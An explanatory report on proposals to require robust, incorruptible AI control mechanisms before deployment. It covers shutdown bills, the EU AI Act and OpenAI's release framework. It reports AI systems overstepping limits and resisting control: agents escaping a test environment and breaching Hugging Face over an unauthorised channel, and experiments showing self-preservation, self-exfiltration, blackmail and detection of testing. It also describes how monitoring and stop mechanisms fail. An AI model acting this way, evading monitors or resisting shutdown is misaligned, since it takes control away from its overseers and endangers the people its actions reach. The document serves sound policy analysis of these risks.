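# Requiring robust, incorruptible control mechanisms before AI systems are deployed

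## What the requirement says and the questions it raises

One proposal in AI safety is that nobody should deploy a powerful AI system until its developer has shown that people can limit, correct and stop the system, and that nothing, including the system itself, can take this ability away. In its strict form, the proposal rules out deployment until this condition is met, even if the developer plans to repair the controls later or has had no accidents so far.

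Politicians have taken up milder versions. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) is a joint statement on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. According to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 political leaders endorsed it, citing recent cases in which AI systems gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They want mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. The statement is not binding, and the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. Mandatory testing is also much weaker than the strict requirement, because it makes developers find out whether their controls work but does not make them stop if the controls fail. A coalition came closer with a declaration in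 March 2026, which The News International reported in *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its members want an off-switch for powerful systems and a ban on building systems that resist being turned off. Legislators have also drafted kill-switch bills.

### The terms, and an example

A control mechanism is any means by which people limit, monitor, correct or stop an AI system. Suppose a software company builds an agent to run its servers. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out long tasks by itself. This one restarts machines, installs updates, moves data and opens accounts for new staff. The engineers keep three control mechanisms: a stop command, a list of machines the agent may not touch, and an approval step before it deletes anything. They plan to sell the agent to other firms after six months.

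Deployment is the use of a system for real work, so in this case it starts on the first day of those six months, not with the first sale. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use only by the organisation that developed it. External deployment makes the system available to customers or the public.

A robust mechanism works at a stated level of reliability across a stated range of conditions, including deliberate attempts to defeat it. If the stop command works 999 times in 1,000 on ordinary working days, the engineers still don't know how reliably it would work during an attack. An incorruptible mechanism cannot be disabled, altered or made ineffective by the system it governs or by anyone without authority. The invented company already has a problem here, because its stop command travels over the servers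 that the agent maintains, and the agent could accidentally break it with a clumsy update.

Self-modification makes it harder to test controls before deployment. It includes a system changing its own code, memory, tools or weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour), as well as building its successor. If a system is allowed to install its own next version, engineers may soon be relying on controls they tested on a different system.

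### Control while the system acts, oversight afterwards

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes between "control" and "oversight", which people often use interchangeably. Control is operational and aims to prevent failures by acting before or during the system's work. Oversight is review after the event, or a policy and governance function. The approval step in the server example is control. The engineer who reads the agent's logs on Friday exercises oversight. If the agent wiped a customer database on Tuesday, she learns why, but too late to prevent the loss. Oversight can also take place before release. Manheim and Homewood include red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, but they add that such preventive work ultimately depends on a control to act on what the testers find.

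The strict requirement concerns control, which is the more demanding of the two. Somebody must either define in advance what the system may do or judge its actions on the spot. Engineers routinely do the first for a fuel injection pump because they can list its possible states. A company's servers keep changing, and Manheim and Homewood draw on basic control theory to argue that nobody can design controls that limit failure where the context changes or the scope of action is unbounded. Judging actions on the spot is also difficult, because a person who approves two hundred deletions a day stops reading them, and some organisations put a human in the loop only as a formality. Manheim and Homewood think it is still far from clear whether anyone can ever control frontier systems robustly.

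### Five things the demand leaves open

A rule based on this requirement would have to specify which systems it covers, at what stage it applies, what the control mechanism must withstand, what counts as evidence, and who may refuse.

Taken literally, "an AI system" includes a spam filter. Manheim and Homewood mention a text-adventure game, AI Dungeon, as a case where control is arguably unnecessary. Many proposals therefore apply the requirement only above a capability threshold. Such a threshold would miss systems like the server agent, whose model may be two generations old even though it holds administrator rights on every machine the company owns. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a related point, that showing a system can complete a task reveals little about when it will attempt the task, how reliably it will succeed, or whether its deployment permits the harm in question.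 A rule based on permissions would cover the agent, but also many ordinary systems that nobody worries about.

It matters just as much whether a rule applies at training, internal use or release. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) finds that regulation in the United States and the European Union focuses mainly on release. Yet internal systems often run with fewer safeguards. Companies use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and may give them write access to experimental code or the power to launch training runs. In the example, a check at the point of sale comes six months after the agent received its administrator rights. An earlier check is hard to time, because engineers adjust internal systems continuously and have no release date that would set the time for a test. Kwon and Casper argue that no single checkpoint captures the combined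 risk once a system can call on other AI systems, change the code they depend on and start training runs. A requirement that a developer meets only once is therefore poorly suited to such a system.

Another question is what the mechanism must withstand. A network switch might fail and delay the stop command. A thief with an engineer's password might approve deletions. An agent instructed to keep the servers running might treat the stop command as another outage to repair. Engineers can estimate the risk of a switch failing from how often switches fail. It is harder to estimate the risk from a thief, who looks for weaknesses the engineers missed. A capable agent might do the same, with the advantage of working inside the system all day. The definition of "incorruptible" also guards only against people without authority, so a mechanism that met it perfectly would still obey an employee with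 the right permissions. Kwon and Casper note that such an employee could turn an internal system towards harmful goals, on purpose or through badly written instructions.

Evidence is where I would expect most of the arguments to happen in practice, were the rule ever written.

Suppose the engineers send the stop command a thousand times on a test cluster and the agent halts every time. This is evidence of how the agent behaves in tests, but it may not behave the same way in deployment. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that developers may never have tested a safeguard with the permissions and components of the real deployment. Testing can also change the agent's behaviour. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that models can now often detect that someone is testing them, which makes the results less trustworthy.

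*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) scored existing studies for validity and found weak plausibility, which it attributes to immature evaluation science rather than low risk. This finding will lead a regulator to permit deployment if the test is proof of danger, but to refuse it if the test is proof of control. Manheim and Homewood put the burden on the developer, who must argue for each risk that the chosen mechanisms suffice and explain how they deal with known failure modes, rather than merely state that a human is in the loop.

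The remaining question is who has the power to refuse deployment. If the head of operations needs the agent running by the end of the quarter and also signs off its controls, the requirement is a formality. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) object that AI companies have largely defined the risk thresholds for their own models. They want government, academia and civil society to help set these thresholds, and they point to food safety and pharmaceuticals, where manufacturers are not the sole judges of their products. Whoever can refuse deployment must also know that the system exists. Kwon and Casper observe that regulators cannot independently find out which systems a company runs internally, whereas US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors work inside nuclear plants with real-time access to monitoring data.

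### Why before, and why not

One reason to check control mechanisms before deployment is that some harm can't be undone. If the server agent deletes the backups along with the data, improving the approval step later won't restore them. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt quotes the UK's AI Security Institute on a worst case of "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over advanced AI systems".

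Correcting a system later also assumes that it will still accept correction. The Singapore Consensus lists attempted self-preservation, self-exfiltration (a system copying itself out of its developer's control) and blackmail among the behaviours that researchers have observed under specific circumstances in controlled experiments. It is uncertain how far these results carry over, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds the evidence insufficient to determine whether today's capabilities and tendencies would grow into a loss of control. But the case for checking the controls before deployment does not depend on a loss of control being likely, because a developer who finds out that the stop command is broken only when it is needed will be too late to use it.

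However, some faults appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work alone for long periods. Staff saw failures that the existing pre-deployment tests had not caught. They paused access, built new tests from what they had seen, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. When they replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The company concluded, "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior."

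This is a company's account of its own model, though the admission about the tests reflects poorly on the company. It is also weaker evidence against requiring controls before deployment than it first appears. The trial was tolerable because few people had access, somebody was watching, and the pause worked, and these safeguards all had to be in place beforehand.

Delay also keeps benefits from people, and a company that waits may fall behind its competitors. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. According to Hunt, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said at Davos that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries followed suit. Competitive pressure is a serious objection for any single company, but a weaker objection to the rule itself, because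 it mostly shows that the rule would have to bind everyone. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort largely for that reason.

### Three positions

The strictest position is to prohibit development until control is certain enough. Its best-known text is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, an AI think tank (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control, and until the public firmly supports it. The statement has more than 70,000 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. The initial signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as well as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who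 disagree on most other issues.

The statement settles some of the five matters and leaves others open. It covers only superintelligence, and it applies to development, well before deployment. Even its scope is a little imprecise, because the statement describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release by Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, says "most". The statement calls for agreement among scientists as evidence but doesn't specify what would have to convince them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

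Other campaigners do want a ban. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* rejects pre-deployment evaluation as far too little, arguing that no technical solution is in sight for keeping humans in control of much more capable systems. If that is right, the statement's condition will not be met soon, and for now its demand has the same effect as a ban. Miotti, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, reports that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a prohibition bill in September 2026. Brakel (2026), in *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement*, makes a narrower demand for limits on the use of AI to build better AI until researchers have made it safe.

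If-then commitments tie safeguards to what a model can do. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, set out the form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must delay deployment or development if they are not ready. The capability that triggers this duty is called a "tripwire". In his example, the tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer may then deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy nor store the model. For the server agent, a commitment might require that, if the agent can alter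 the machines that carry its stop command, the command run on hardware the agent cannot reach.

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published frameworks along these lines by the time Karnofsky wrote, and he thought regulators could enforce them too. The frameworks are attractive because people who disagree about how near the danger is can still agree on what should happen if it arrives. But they work only if someone notices when a model has crossed a threshold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that capabilities may interact in poorly understood ways, which makes this hard to tell.

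OpenAI has made the fullest case for staged release with correction, which it calls iterative deployment. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company explains that it once expected advanced AI to arrive in a sudden jump, so it held back GPT-2 at first. It now expects a continuous series of systems, in which developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one. It foresees limiting riskier models to constrained environments or trusted users. Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to where this puts the burden of proof. According to Fortune (2025), he argued that the post subtly biases the company towards release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, which is close to the reverse of the strict requirement.

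Staged release also relies heavily on the assumption that the next system will resemble the last. OpenAI says insights from earlier models are useful but not definitive for future ones. If an agent installs its own successor, a single overnight update could produce a system unlike the one engineers studied.

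## Shutdown laws in the United States and Europe

Legislators who want people to stay in control of AI have mostly asked for the simplest control mechanism, a way to turn the system off. The main texts are a Californian bill from 2024, two bills that members of the US Congress proposed in 2026, and two articles of the European Union's AI Act. As of early December 2026, none of these shutdown duties applied to anyone. The texts are still worth studying because a law has to specify details that a campaign can leave vague, such as which machines must stop, how quickly, and on whose order.

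### SB 1047: a switch before training

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million. It would also have applied to versions of those models that were fine-tuned (trained further on additional data) using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of over $10 million. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

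Before starting to train such a model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. A full shutdown would stop the model's training and the operation of the model and all its "derivatives" under the developer's control. Derivatives include plain copies, copies with lighter fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software. If the company in the server example had trained a model of this size, a full shutdown would stop any further training, as well as the model and the server agent built on it, on every machine the company controlled.

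The strict requirement applies before deployment, and this check would have come even earlier. The earlier timing suits agents, because developers often train them with working software tools, and an agent can do damage before its training is complete.

The bill did not specify how reliable the switch had to be or under what conditions it had to work, and it did not define "promptly". It left such details to a written safety protocol, in which the developer had to describe when it would order a full shutdown and state its obligations clearly enough for an outsider to check whether it had met them. From 2026 an independent auditor would have reviewed compliance every year, and a senior officer would have signed a statement to the state's Attorney General. In effect, the auditor would have checked the developer against requirements the developer had written itself. A developer could therefore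 have made the audit easy by promising little, subject to how a court interpreted "promptly".

SB 1047 also required developers to assess a covered model before using it for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance. They had to determine whether it could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They had to record their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and could not use or release the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. Because these duties applied before the first such use, even if the model was never sold, they would have covered internal deployment, which Kwon and Casper found regulators mostly neglect. The testing procedure also had to address the possibility that someone could use a model to modify models or to create another large one in a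 way that leads to critical harm.

According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, the bill also required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources that a customer was using to train an advanced model. This is a sensible backup because it works even if the developer is unwilling or unable to act, although it covers only training.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the most expensive models and ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He warned that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. The server agent's model, for example, could have cost far less than $100 million to train. But his objection supports covering more systems and does not count against requiring a switch for the largest ones.

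### The AI Kill Switch Act, clause by clause

The idea returned in Congress two years later, when Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. According to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down.

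The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in the text that Lieu posted, covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. It applies only to companies that operate such a system, offer it to third parties through an online service or similar means, and, together with their affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would revise these definitions every year, considering among other things what the systems can do and how companies distribute the systems' weights.

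Under its revenue test, H.R. 9917 would cover a developer only after its system had earned half a billion dollars in a calendar year, which is long after deployment. A new company with a very capable model and few customers would be exempt. The bill would therefore require a switch on systems already in wide use, without making one a prerequisite for deployment.

The Secretary would have to issue rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. The rules would require each covered company to maintain the ability to stop inference (running a trained model to produce answers or actions), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. Unlike SB 1047, the bill does not mention training in this list.

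The rules may also provide for a graduated response. When there is credible evidence of risk, a company might slow the system, cut its computing power, disable one of its capabilities, suspend it, move the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version, or shut it down completely. In the server example, engineers who suspect that the agent is deleting the wrong files could remove its ability to delete files but let it keep restarting machines.

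Companies would have to report any "covered incident" to the Secretary within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The bill lists four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
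- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions without permission or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

This list is the closest any of the legal texts comes to defining "incorruptible". The clause on sabotage does not specify a culprit, so it could cover a disloyal employee as well as the system. Three of the four kinds require no damage, so the government could step in when a system interferes with its off-switch, before anybody is hurt. However, fifteen days is a long time to wait for a report of such interference, and SB 1047 would have required one within 72 hours.

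The Secretary may order proportionate action, up to a full shutdown, after determining that an incident has occurred and consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order itself and Homeland Security would get no direct access to its servers. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force in the meantime, and the request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

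After the company confirms that it has complied, officials would have to verify this through audits, operating data or inspections. The bill requires no other check on the switch, and this one comes after the emergency. The Secretary would have general powers to investigate, and the department would publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down.

Violations would cost up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for breaching the rules on emergency orders. The lower maximum is more than the roughly $1.4 million a day that a company just reaching the revenue threshold earns from its system. The higher maximum is about a seventh of the daily revenue of a company earning $50 billion a year. If a technical defect causes a violation and the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it, the law treats the violation as if it had not happened. A company could therefore discover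 in an emergency that its switch was broken, repair it within 30 days, and pay no penalty for the defect.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test of the bill

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The bill might not have covered that breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began during an internal evaluation using an unreleased OpenAI model, whereas the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" and applies to systems that companies offer to third parties.

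The exclusion for tests is reasonable, because companies would have a reason to test less if every act of sabotage that red-teamers provoked led to a federal report. But Hugging Face had not agreed to be part of a test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and Homeland Security could argue that the test no longer met this definition once the agent was acting on another company's systems. OpenAI could reply that the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it does not define. A better exclusion would apply only while the effects of a test remain inside the test environment.

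Whether the bill covers unreleased models depends on the meaning of "such technology." A model counts as covered technology based on the cost of its computing power, whether or not it is on sale. But the company must offer "such technology" to third parties and earn the required $500 million from it. If the phrase means the particular model, an unreleased model can never bring its developer under the law. If it means AI systems of that size in general, a large developer qualifies through the products it already sells. Congress could settle this in one sentence, which would be worth doing because the newest and least understood models are those not yet released.

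### Senator Kennedy's button and Senator Paul's objection

John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, proposed a simpler rule in his AI Emergency Button Act. According to Anews, he said the act would require anyone who sells an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. Making the switch a condition of sale is much closer to a prerequisite than what H.R. 9917 requires. It would still come too late for the server agent's first six months. Kennedy would also leave the decision to use the switch to the companies, which earn money from the products they would be stopping.

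On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky did. Paul objected that such an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of drug prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. The next day Paul told reporters that it would be "crazy" to regulate an entire industry in one day on the Senate floor without hearing from the people who work in it, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

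Paul's point about scope is a fair criticism of a rule that depends on the word "advanced". Lieu and Moran's cost threshold largely avoids this problem, since a program that checks prescriptions does not take $100 million of computing power to build. But the program might run on a model that did, and would then stop working if the developer shut that model down.

Both bills will lapse if they have not passed when the new Congress convenes on 3 January, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported in September that Kennedy's bill, Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence and a safety bill from Josh Hawley all lacked a timetable for a vote. H.R. 9917 was still with the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants a vote before 3 January, but he will have more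 influence after that date. House Democrats have elected him caucus chair, and his party won majorities in both chambers in November, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. However, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on 4 December about which of the several ideas under discussion, including a kill switch, could make it into a final law.

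California has taken up the question that H.R. 9917 leaves to voluntary standards. A state order of 18 September 2026 raised the idea of independent checks that a shutdown switch works, with a report due on 16 November. To be useful, such a check would have to be run by outsiders, who would give the stop command without warning while the system was busy, time how long the last process took to end, and repeat the test with part of the equipment out of order. This would inconvenience customers, and developers would probably ask to run the test on a separate copy of the system. That would be less disruptive, but it would reveal less about the copy that people depend on.

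### The stop button in the EU AI Act

The European Union has already passed a law requiring a stop button. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, a category that depends largely on what a system is used for. Software that screens job applicants is high-risk, for example, even if it is cheap, but an expensive frontier model does not qualify merely because it is powerful. This is roughly the approach Newsom preferred.

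Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, guard against over-relying on it, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

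The last condition is important for agents. If an engineer cuts off the server agent halfway through an update, the machine it was working on may not restart. A safe halt might mean letting the agent finish or undo the current step, which takes longer and briefly relies on the agent's cooperation. The US bills address disruption to services but do not require the system itself to stop safely.

Under the EU's rules, the provider builds the stop button, but the customer's staff would normally press it, and they would stop only their own system. H.R. 9917 covers a developer's ability to stop a model for everyone. A thorough regime would probably need both, because the customer notices trouble first and only the developer can act on a fault in every copy it runs.

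Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. It suggests backups and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, and requires systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit their weaknesses. The requirement on third parties covers a thief who uses a stolen password, but it fits less well when a system interferes with its own stop button, because the system is hardly a third party. A regulator would instead have to argue under Article 14 that people cannot effectively oversee a system that can disable its stop button.

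A provider must meet these duties before it puts a high-risk system on the market or into service, and the Act counts a provider's own first use of the system as putting it into service. For most high-risk uses, however, the provider assesses its own compliance, so the evidence of compliance is weaker than the requirement suggests. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already under EU safety law, such as toys and lifts.

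### A stop that took two and a half hours

On 20 September 2026 an alert went off at OpenAI during a training run. Staff acknowledged it within three minutes. The automatic stop then failed, and staff ended the run about two and a half hours after the alert.

Monitoring worked in this case and people responded quickly, so almost all of the delay came between noticing the problem and stopping the run. It is hard to know how the laws would have applied. OpenAI was able to stop the run, in the sense that its staff eventually did. SB 1047 covered training and required a prompt shutdown, but a court would have had to decide whether two and a half hours is prompt. H.R. 9917 does not list training among the things a company must be able to stop, and even if it did, its 30-day exception could have excused the defect in the automatic stop.

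A law could set a time limit for shutdown, but the limit would have to depend on what the system can do while people are trying to stop it. Two and a half hours may be tolerable for a chatbot that gives bad legal advice, whereas an agent with administrator rights could delete all of a company's backups in a fraction of that time.

The automatic stop's failure is a reason to require a second way of stopping a system, since the run ended only because staff could end it themselves. One failure does not establish a failure rate, which would also require knowing how often the automatic stop had worked. In November, OpenAI announced a faster stop system.

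### What a developer's switch cannot reach

Some developers publish a model's weights, which lets anyone with suitable hardware download and run the model. The developer can then shut down only its own copies. SB 1047 accounted for this by limiting a full shutdown to copies "controlled by a developer". H.R. 9917 is aimed at companies that provide access through online services, so it might not cover a company that only publishes weights. The Secretary could widen the definition, but developers would still be unable to shut down copies run by others.

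With open weights, the decision to publish is the last chance to apply control. SB 1047 reflected this. Its shutdown duty covered only the copies under the developer's control, but its duty to take reasonable care before release extended to derivatives in general, whoever ran them. Critics of the bill could object that a developer cannot foresee what strangers will do with a model. That is true, and because nobody can undo publication, it makes publishing a very capable model a serious step.

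Copies of a model can also end up elsewhere without permission. SB 1047 required protection against sophisticated attackers and classed the theft or escape of weights as a safety incident. H.R. 9917 treats a system's unauthorised access to its own weights as a loss of control. It also requires the company to keep the weights after a shutdown order, which investigators need to find out what went wrong, so the company still has to guard them.

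Stopping a model also does not necessarily stop the programs it has set up. Suppose the server agent has scheduled a script to clear old files every night. The script is ordinary software, so it will keep running after the engineers turn off the model that wrote it. To stop all of the agent's activity, they would need a record of everything it has installed.

Shutting down a model can also disrupt the services that depend on it. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that businesses relying on a model would lose it when the government orders a shutdown. If hospitals or power companies are among them, turning the model off could do more harm than the incident. SB 1047 required developers to consider such disruption, and H.R. 9917 requires the Secretary to consider it when writing the rules. Moving customers to an earlier version would help,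 unless it has the same fault. The more firms depend on a model, the more reluctant everyone will be to stop it, so even a working switch may go unused unless those firms have an alternative.

### Who could refuse a release

H.R. 9917 lets the Secretary stop a system only after an incident, and it gives no power to prevent a system's release. SB 1047 would have prohibited releases that posed an unreasonable risk, but the developer would have judged the risk first, and the Attorney General could have enforced the law only against a developer who judged badly.

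The most prominent federal safety bill is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the bill would require developers of frontier models to disclose details of their systems, write plans for severe risks and report safety incidents to the authorities. Independent verification organisations would also review their work. A developer could meet all of these requirements, receive an unfavourable review and still release the model, although the review might make it more cautious about being sued.

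Trahan has been rewriting the bill. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Outsiders would then at least know when a system was building its successor. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and by 26 November Trahan had published an outline but no new text.

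The bill could also determine whether California can require its independent checks. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the bill, as introduced, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in areas including third-party auditing. A mandatory outside test of a kill switch looks very much like third-party auditing. Trahan's outline would preserve state laws that protect people better than the federal one, but someone would still have to decide which laws do so.

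Anthropic has drafted a bill, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis have each proposed a body to review frontier models. Hassabis's would be a standards body. If developers did not have to wait for its approval, a reviewing body could criticise a release but not prevent it, however expert it was. The accord that several AI companies signed with President Trump in September has a similar weakness because, AP reports, it relies largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external auditors.

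A roadmap from the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, would give the government authority to halt the deployment of AI models that pose catastrophic risks, according to Lau and colleagues. Congress has not adopted it, and American developers still largely decide for themselves whether a model is ready for release.

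## Release rules at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the safety case

Developers can bind themselves through if-then commitments of the kind Karnofsky described, even if no law makes them wait. OpenAI had to apply its own version in 2026, when it prepared to release a model in its highest risk category only weeks after its agents had broken into another company.

### OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches "High" until the company has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model that reaches "Critical" also requires sufficient safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a Critical model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding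 each step.

The Critical rule comes close to the strict requirement because, like the shutdown duty in SB 1047, it applies before anyone inside or outside the company uses the model for real work.

Both rules depend on the word "sufficiently", and OpenAI decides what it means without needing anyone outside the company to agree. OpenAI explained when it updated the framework that a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and can recommend approval, further evaluation or stronger protections. The company's leaders then accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions. The technology news site The Decoder reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements, subject to conditions, if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections.

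A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model if the risk left after safeguards exceeds an acceptable level. The company must also record why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification would fail. This is useful because engineers then know in advance which changes should make them repeat the review.

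The same document defines loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and sorts models into three tiers. In the highest tier, monitoring can no longer reliably detect or rule out that a model is evading human control. A clean monitoring record would then be poor evidence of safety, so the developer would need limits that work even when nobody has noticed a problem. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

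### The July breach and the pauses in training

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 began when OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 took part in the breach, according to *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) in the Brazilian magazine Exame.

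OpenAI immediately paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools to reach the internet. Staff then reviewed the paused work to decide what could safely resume. On 7 August they determined that an unreleased model called Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. On 18 August OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which disclosed a further two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on the latest models the company intended to deploy. The largest planned training run remained on hold.

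OpenAI cited the breach and preliminary evidence about Astra as its reasons. Before starting the large run, it wanted to train and evaluate at a smaller scale, check its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behave as intended. It did not say what score or failure rate would be good enough, so an outsider could not have predicted when the run would start or objected that it started too early.

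Safeguards under the Critical rule may also come too late. A developer learns what a model can do by training and testing it, so the model may have a dangerous capability for some time before anyone rates it. OpenAI, for example, extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools only after the determination of 7 August. The company reduces this delay by sometimes treating a model as over a threshold when it cannot rule out that the model has crossed it. A stricter rule would apply the Critical safeguards from the first day of training to any model that might plausibly reach the Critical threshold, but developers would then spend money protecting against some models that turn out to be harmless.

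OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. It aims for the system to alert staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), a significant amount of Astra training and evaluation was still on hold in mid-August, until staff could move it to more secure environments.

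### Releasing a Critical model

After further evaluations, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. It announced this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

OpenAI can therefore release a model rated Critical if its safeguards meet a higher standard. It met that standard for GPT-6 Astra partly by restricting access. A limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying customers were due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI reserved the strongest cyber functions for a small group of trusted testers. It also trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably and added monitoring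 that could stop apparently unauthorised activity.

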